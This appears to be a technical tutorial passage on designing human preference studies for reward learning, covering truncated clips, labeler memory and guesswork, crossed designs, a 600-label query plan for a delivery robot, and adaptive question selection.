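| Key | 73% | 73% |
| No key | 35% | 73% |

The early stop causes a reversal even though the reward is Markov. Giving the suffixes the same ending would not help if both clips still stopped before the chest opened, because labelers would still expect different outcomes. Showing the outcome means they no longer have to guess it.

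Guesses about future reward can affect labels on truncated clips the most, because the labeler has to guess what happens in every later step. If an agent can earn a reward of up to 1 per step in a 100-step episode, a labeler who sees only the first 20 steps has to guess how much of the remaining 80 the agent will earn. There is no future reward to guess if the clip runs to the end of the episode and the labeler knows it is the end.

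Labelers who judge by regret also have to think about the future. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use the fact that when two clips start in the same state of a deterministic environment, comparing their regret is the same as comparing each clip's partial return plus the highest return still available from its final state. The same precaution therefore works for both kinds of labeler.

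A designer who must use truncated clips can include the labeler's guess in the model. Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, one of whom wrongly believed that it could pass through walls. From comparisons of three-step clips, the method recovered the same reward from both people, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the guesses up to eight times larger slowed learning significantly. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, especially when the guesses were large.

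Results from three-step clips on a small grid are a poor guide to how many comparisons a human study would need. In the chest example, the model would again need a final state that records whether the agent has the key.

### How far instructions and interfaces can help

A designer can ask labelers not to guess, instead of modelling their guesses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how well this works. They taught people a delivery game on a grid, in which the reward was −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for the destination. People then chose between short paths that started in the same place. Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could count how often people chose the path with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

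Some groups saw the relevant score for each path on the screen, some learned beforehand how to calculate it, and others saw only a reworded question. Each pair of figures in the table compares a control group with a group that the researchers tried to steer towards that rule.

| Method | People per group | Answers matching partial return | Answers matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
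| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people's answers match partial return more closely. The change takes a designer no extra effort, but its effect was fairly small, and the value of where the path ended still influenced people's choices. Even when people could see the partial return on the screen, a quarter of answers went against it. The researchers had not told this group to use the partial return, so a direct instruction might have had a larger effect.

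Their shortlist also included the question "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This is closer to what a designer of truncated clips needs, but they chose the "immediate outcomes" wording, so the experiment gives no evidence about how well the shortlisted question works.

People trained to use partial return, the assumed rule, followed it more often than the control group, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what could be identified from partial-return comparisons in the game.

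Instructions can also remove the dependence on past events that the study is looking for. A labeler told to "judge only the immediate outcomes" may decide that an earlier key pickup is irrelevant and value the treasure equally with and without it. In the delivery game, the researchers could check the answers against the true rewards. The designer of a real study can't do this, so it is safer to tell labelers that the episode is over than to tell them which events to count.

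### Checks that change only the presentation

Another approach keeps the four trajectories of the crossed design and changes how labelers see them. A trajectory's reward does not depend on playback speed. If the contrast changes with the presentation, then memory, attention or guesswork accounts for at least part of the change. The interpretations in the table come from reasoning about the design, not from experiments on each check.

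| Change | If the contrast moves away from zero | If the contrast moves towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| Play the clips at twice the speed | Labelers had been forgetting the prefix | Labelers may be missing events at the higher speed |
| Show a written list of earlier events | Labelers had forgotten or overlooked an event that matters to them | A vivid moment or a false memory had caused part of the contrast |
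| Pause for ten seconds at the fork | Labelers had needed more time to take in the prefix | The prefix has a short-lived effect, or labelers forget it |
| Add "the episode ends here" to a truncated clip | Guesses about the future had hidden part of the contrast | Guesses about the future had caused part of the contrast |

The speed check works because it changes how long the labeler has to remember an event without changing the lag in steps. At 30 steps per second, a lag of 40 steps takes 1.3 seconds, and doubling the speed cuts this to 0.7 seconds, which is unlikely to make much difference. At two steps per second, doubling the speed cuts the delay from 20 seconds to 10, which is more likely to reveal an effect of forgetting.

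If the contrast is smaller after a pause, labelers may have forgotten that the agent has the key, or the prefix may have put them in a mood that has since faded. Adding the written list to the paused version can separate these explanations. If the list restores the contrast, labelers had probably forgotten the key; otherwise, a faded mood is more likely.

The list itself can also influence the labeler's judgment. A labeler who reads only "step 31: picks up the key" may conclude that the key is supposed to matter. To avoid this, the designer can list several events for both prefixes, including some that nobody expects to matter, and word them all neutrally.

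In the chest example, labelers who see the caption "the episode ends here" know that the agent never gets the treasure. The chest ending is then worth 0 after both prefixes, against 0.5 for the rest spot. Labelers choose the chest ending 27% of the time whether or not the agent has the key, so the false contrast disappears. Extending the clips until the chest opens also removes the false contrast, and it shows labelers that the chest is unlocked.

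Repeated pairs are the baseline for all these checks, because labelers sometimes change their answers even when the presentation stays the same. If every labeler chooses the treasure with probability 0.73, two answers from the same labeler agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. If a new presentation lowers the probability of choosing the treasure to 0.5, a labeler's answers to the old and new versions agree only half the time. The designer should space the repeats widely so that labelers don't recall their earlier answers.

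Repeated questions can also show that labelers disagree with each other. If 73% of answers favour the treasure but labelers give the same answer as before on 95% of repeated questions, most of the disagreement is between labelers rather than from individuals changing their answers. Some labelers may think the key matters while others do not, and a single reward model would then describe neither group well.

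These checks need more answers than the contrast itself. Suppose labelers choose the treasure 73% of the time in one of the contrast's questions and 27% in the other, and adding a pause changes these rates to 62% and 38%. The difference in log-odds then falls from about 2 to about 1. Detecting that change with 80% power takes about 147 independent answers to each of the four questions, by the same calculation that gives 20 per question for the original contrast. A study with a limited budget can reserve the checks for one or two contrasts that would change what the agent does.

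### When people stand by their judgment

If a check shows that a contrast comes from peak-end judgment, researchers still have to decide whether to remove it. Some people may value a trajectory that finishes well, even after seeing that its total reward is lower. A history-dependent reward can represent such a preference if the hidden state is the highest reward so far and the reward given at the end of the episode equals half of that peak plus half of the last step's reward. Comparisons alone cannot show whether a person has this reward in mind or has misjudged the total, because both produce the same answers.

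Kahneman and colleagues argue that choosing the longer trial in their cold-water experiment was a mistake. They doubt that anyone would keep a hand in slowly warming water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel instead. No participant mentioned an advantage worth the extra discomfort, and most wrongly reported that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. An agent trained on such choices could learn to prolong an unpleasant procedure so that it ended more gently.

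But the memory is also part of what happens to a person, and it can affect what they do later. In the colonoscopy trial, 53% of patients with the gentler ending returned for another procedure, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but after adjustment for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher for the gentler-ending group, with a 95% interval from 2% to 96%. People may have good reason to want a less unpleasant memory if it leads them to accept useful screening. The case is stronger when the memory is the purpose of the activity, as with a film or a holiday.

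Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one. They see this as a conflict that may have no simple answer. Experience usually seems a better basis for a choice than a description, but these patients would be relying on a faulty memory of the experience.

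Labelers who are forced to add up rewards may not agree with that rule. After training in the delivery game, people rated how often they agreed that the path with the better score was the better path, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 4.2 when the score was partial return and 6.3 when it included the best possible future. These ratings concern the future rather than the peak, but they show that people can follow a rule without endorsing it.

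After the main study, a designer can show labelers a pair again, with a timeline of events and an explanation of how the peak or the ending may have influenced them, and ask them to reconsider. If they change their answer, the designer has grounds to treat the original as an error, and if they keep it, there is a case for including the effect in the reward. Because a timeline draws attention to the total and a replay to the vivid moments, an answer that a labeler keeps in both formats is better evidence of what they value than an answer they keep in only one.

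## A complete query plan with a fixed number of labels

Suppose a study can collect 600 labels for a delivery robot that carries locked boxes around an office building. Handing over a box is worth 1 if the robot has already collected the key from reception, and 0 otherwise. The robot carries the key in a closed drawer, so after reception the recorded state looks the same with or without it. The robot can also take the box to the mail room, which is worth 0.5 whether or not it has the key. With β = 2, labelers prefer the handover to the mail room 73% of the time with the key and 27% without it, as in the treasure example. The designer doesn't know any of this and starts with a list of suspicions.

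The work goes in this order:

1. List the earlier events that might matter and the lag of each.
2. Run a pilot that shows labelers different amounts of the prefix.
3. Choose the lengths of the prefix and the suffixes.
4. Build a crossed table for each suspected event.
5. Add comparisons across prefixes.
6. Test the fitted reward model on new trajectories in which only a distant event differs.

| Stage | Labels | Division |
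|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 120 | Six prefix lengths, 20 each |
| Crossed tables | 300 | Five tables, 60 each |
| Across prefixes | 100 | Five events, 20 each to start with |
| Held-out test | 80 | 40 new journeys in two versions |

### The list, the pilot and the lengths

The fork is at step 61 and the handover at step 71. The designer suspects five events:

| Event | Steps before the fork | Lag to the handover |
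|---|---|---|
| Blocks a corridor | 10 | 20 |
| Drops the box | 20 | 30 |
| Collects the key | 30 | 40 |
| Drives through a spill | 40 | 50 |
| Leaves the box unattended | 50 | 60 |

The pilot uses simulated journeys that contain all five events. Labelers see the last 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 steps of the prefix and then choose between the handover and the mail room. Each extra ten steps reveals one more event. If only the key matters, the share choosing the handover rises from 50% at 25 steps to 73% at 35, under the same assumptions as the earlier search for the lag.

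With 20 answers per length, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for each percentage and about 15 for the difference between two lengths, so the true rise of 23 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. Even if nothing in the prefix mattered, more than half of pilots would show a rise of at least 20 points between some pair of neighbouring lengths.

So the pilot can rank the lags, but it doesn't justify removing an event from the list. Events can also mask each other. Labelers who have seen the robot drop the box may already consider it ruined, so an earlier spill makes no difference. The ranking still helps decide which table to build first. If the largest change comes in a stretch whose listed event later turns out not to matter, something unlisted in that stretch may be responsible.

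The crossed tables need the full 60-step prefix, because nothing shorter shows that the robot never collected the key. The suffixes can be short. If the episode ends at step 75, and labelers know that it does, they have little time to forget the prefix and don't have to guess what happens afterward. If each shared prefix is played once, the whole study then takes 56,400 steps of viewing, or just under four hours at four steps per second.

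### The crossed tables and the comparisons across prefixes

Each crossed table varies one suspected event and leaves the other four out of both prefixes. Each table gets 60 labels, 30 for each of its two comparisons. Testing each table at the 1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm across the five tables just under 5%. The sample-size formula for crossed designs gives 80% power at that level with 30 answers per comparison, for an effect as strong as 73% against 27%.

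That figure assumes independent answers. If three labelers judge each of ten routes, and answers about the same route correlate at 0.2, the 30 answers are equivalent to about 21 independent ones and the power drops to 63%. In a simulator, it is easy to avoid this by generating 30 routes and collecting one answer on each.

The plan has little slack, as these variations show:

| Effect | Tables | Answers per comparison | Level per table | Power |
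|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% against 27% | 5 | 30 | 1% | 80% |
| 73% against 27% | 10 | 15 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 60% against 40% | 5 | 30 | 1% | 15% |
| 60% against 40% | 1 | 150 | 5% | 93% |

Ten tables would need 680 labels for the crossed comparisons alone. With the weaker effect, the study will probably miss the dependence, and a significant result would overstate it. With 30 answers per comparison, the estimated difference in log-odds must be at least 1.36 to pass the 1% test, but the true value is 0.81, so any effect the study finds will look at least 1.7 times as large as it is. A designer who expects a weak effect should choose one event and use all 300 labels on it.

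The next 100 labels compare a handover after an event with a handover without it. If the detour to reception loses 0.2, the journey with the key is again better by 0.8. Twenty answers estimate that difference with a standard error of about 0.3, which is precise enough to show that fetching the key is better, but not by how much.

Blocking a corridor is different because people may dislike it equally whatever the robot does next, so its crossed table shows no contrast. If it loses 0.2, the preference across prefixes is 60% to 40%, which 20 labels cannot distinguish from an even split. Even using all 100 labels would put the preference only two standard errors from even. It makes sense to look at the crossed tables first and then move the corridor labels to the events that could change the robot's route.

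### The swapped-event test

For the last 80 labels, the designer takes 40 new journeys and makes two versions of each, one with the key and one without. The two versions are identical after the fork. Labelers choose between the handover and the mail room in each version, and the designer counts how often the reward model predicts their choice.

A memoryless model has to make the same prediction for both versions, so it is right 73% of the time in one and 27% in the other, or 50% overall. A model that has learned the role of the key is right 73% of the time, the highest accuracy possible with labelers this noisy. The gap between the two models' overall accuracies is about four standard errors.

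An ordinary held-out test could easily miss the problem. If the robot has the key in 90% of the test journeys, a memoryless model that always predicts the handover would score 68%, and the correct model would score 73%. With 80 labels, that gap is within one standard error.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports a similar test that shows how large the hidden failure can be. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube was always red. A standard preference model ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 54% after the researchers swapped them. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model was mostly favouring the wrong cube. Colour should not have affected the ranking. The key test is for the opposite failure, where the designer changes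 something that should matter and the model's prediction stays the same.

Swapping events in the model's input needs no labels, so the designer can run thousands of such pairs and check whether the predicted difference between the endings changes. The designer uses the 80 labels to find out what people choose.

### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

This plan fixes nearly every question in advance. Many current methods choose each question in light of the earlier answers, often by information gain:

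gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward).

H is entropy in bits, a measure of how hard the answer is to predict, and the average is over the rewards the learner still considers possible. A good question has an answer that is uncertain now but would be predictable if the learner knew the reward.

Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely: a handover is always worth 1, or it is worth 1 only with the key. The learner can ask about the handover and the mail room after either prefix.

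| Prefix | Predicted share for the handover if always worth 1 | If it depends on the key | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 73% | 73% | 0.84 − 0.84 = 0 bits |
| Without the key | 73% | 27% | 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits |

The rule selects the question without the key. About ten answers to that question would typically bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis.

Now suppose the learner considers only Markov rewards, for example that a handover is always worth 1 or always worth 0. Each hypothesis predicts the same answer with and without the key, so both questions score 0.16 bits. If the learner happens to ask about robots with the key, then after about ten answers it assigns 99% probability to a handover being worth 1, and the gain from either question is below 0.01 bits. It then moves on to other topics and never asks about a robot without the key. If it does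 ask both questions by chance, it treats the conflict between the answers as noise.

Bayesian methods, which update probabilities over hypotheses as this learner does, are known to be vulnerable here. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that the same model is used both to gather the data and to fit it. In an experiment from *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), choosing data adaptively led to faster learning than choosing it at random when the model could represent the true curve, but to worse predictions when the model was a straight line and the true curve was not.

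As a remedy, *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) scores questions partly by how well they represent the cases the model will face. It also favours data that counteract the model's existing error. This rule did better than information gain alone. For the delivery robot, a simpler precaution is to add the key hypothesis to the learner's list and not let the algorithm control the crossed tables or the held-out test.

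Choosing questions by information gain can also waste labels on details that never affect behaviour, such as whether a handover is worth 1 or 1.05. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) instead choose questions that make the remaining candidate rewards agree on a set of trajectories typical of the robot's future work. A designer could include deliveries with and without the key in that set, but this helps only if some candidate rewards depend on the key.

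### Two recent methods, and whether they allow memory

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates its own questions by sampling candidate rewards from its current belief distribution, planning the best trajectory for each, and choosing the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. It also alters the environment, for instance by changing a road from grass to gravel, to find settings where the candidate rewards lead to different routes.

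In one test task, a delivery robot navigates a street network, and the method needed around 16 questions in simulation. In a study with 25 people, six questions per task gave a median correlation of 0.78 between the learned and intended navigation rewards, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two alternatives.

As described, CRED does not allow history-dependent rewards, because its reward is a weighted sum of features of each state and action. Its planner would also send the robot to reception only if the visit itself earned a reward, so CRED might never produce a comparison between deliveries with and without the key. A designer who already suspects that the key matters could solve both problems by adding "has the key" to the state.

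Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, address a different problem, which is that information gain is hard to compute for a neural network with thousands of weights. They estimate uncertainty in only 200 directions of the weight space and update the estimate after each answer. To score the available questions, they use it to draw 100 plausible networks. On 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions about 50-step segments, the method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four alternatives. It trained about five times faster than a set of separately trained networks.

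The reward in these experiments depends only on the current state, so this method does not account for the key either. In principle the same updates could apply to a network with memory, though Zhou and Biyik did not test one. The questions also come from a fixed pool of recordings, so if the pool has no deliveries without the key, no question can include one, whatever the selection rule.

The adaptive method of Shehab and colleagues does search for memory. On a 16-cell warehouse task, it started with more than 150,000 candidate machines, kept a sample of 10,000, and used 100 of these to score each round of questions. It found the correct machine in all 15 trials by the time histories reached 12 steps, while randomly chosen questions had ruled out almost no candidates at 20 steps. But it could ask up to 250 questions for each added step, or 2,250 in total, and it put them to an expert's exact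 policy, which provides far more information than 600 noisy human choices.

Once the crossed table shows that the key matters, adaptive questions can help measure how much it matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that makes the learner uncertain about features that earlier teaching covered badly, so that choosing questions by information gain favours those features. The method also tells people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, both steps improved the learned reward.

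Telling labelers to attend to the key would make the crossed table unreliable, because it implies that the key should matter. It could also harm the learned reward later on. When simulated labelers attended only to the uncertain features, their answers gave no information about how to weigh those features against the rest, and in some settings the learned reward got worse after the first few questions.

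### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Good held-out accuracy, but failure when a distant event is swapped | The event nearly always happens in the training data, or the model does not receive the full prefix | Add journeys without the event; give the model the whole prefix |
| Almost everyone picks the same ending after both prefixes | The endings are too unequal | Make the worse ending more attractive |
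| The pilot shows a jump, but the crossed table shows no contrast | Chance, or an unlisted event in the same stretch | Repeat the two lengths; split the stretch |
| The contrast shrinks when labelers see a neutral list of events | A vivid moment or a false memory | Run the other presentation checks before fitting a reward |
| A classifier can identify the prefix from the suffix alone | The robot moves differently after the two prefixes | Match the states at the fork and replay the endings |
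| The contrast appears on only a few routes | A quirk of those recordings | Use more routes with fewer answers on each |
| An adaptive learner keeps asking about one kind of prefix | None of its hypotheses gives the past a role | Add one that does; reserve a fixed share of questions |

### When to use something else

Crossed tables depend on resets, because both prefixes have to end in the same state. The design also fails when the designer cannot name a suspected event and the pilot does not narrow the search to a short stretch. Some lags are also too long to watch. A four-hour delivery round has 14,400 steps at one step per second. Even at 16 times normal speed, watching one prefix of that length takes 15 minutes, so the 380 questions in the crossed tables and the held-out test would take 95 hours.

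An event summary can replace a long prefix. A labeler can read five lines such as "09:10, collects the key from reception" in perhaps 15 seconds, which cuts the 95 hours to about an hour and a half. Summaries also help when resets are impossible, because the designer can write one with the key and one without it and attach both to the same recorded ending. The labeler then has to believe the summary when judging, even though the events it describes may never have happened.

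Like the captions for short clips, a summary covers only the events somebody chose to list. The reward model also needs the list, so a program has to detect the events reliably. If the program misses one key pickup in ten, the study needs 36 answers per comparison instead of 30. The misses affect the trained robot more than the study, because the reward model scores one in ten of its successful deliveries as worthless.

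Asking labelers for their reasons is suitable when the event is unknown. In the cube experiment, a method that used the reason "the cube is larger" ranked 82% of pairs correctly after the colour swap. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, it ranked 78% correctly, compared with 54% for the standard model. But a program supplied those reasons, and they were always correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* acknowledges that reasons from real labelers may be noisy or costly to collect.

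For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected human choices on 350 questions about a simulated off-road robot, along with tags such as "safe clearance" that explained the choices. Adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. That comparison does not measure how much the tags contributed, and the learned reward still scores each step by that step's own features.

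Fixed tags are quick to select but have the same limitation as event summaries. Free text takes longer, and somebody has to read it, but labelers can use it to name an event that nobody listed. If several labelers write "it never went to reception", the designer has a new candidate event to test. People can be wrong about why they chose something, so the key would still need its own crossed table.
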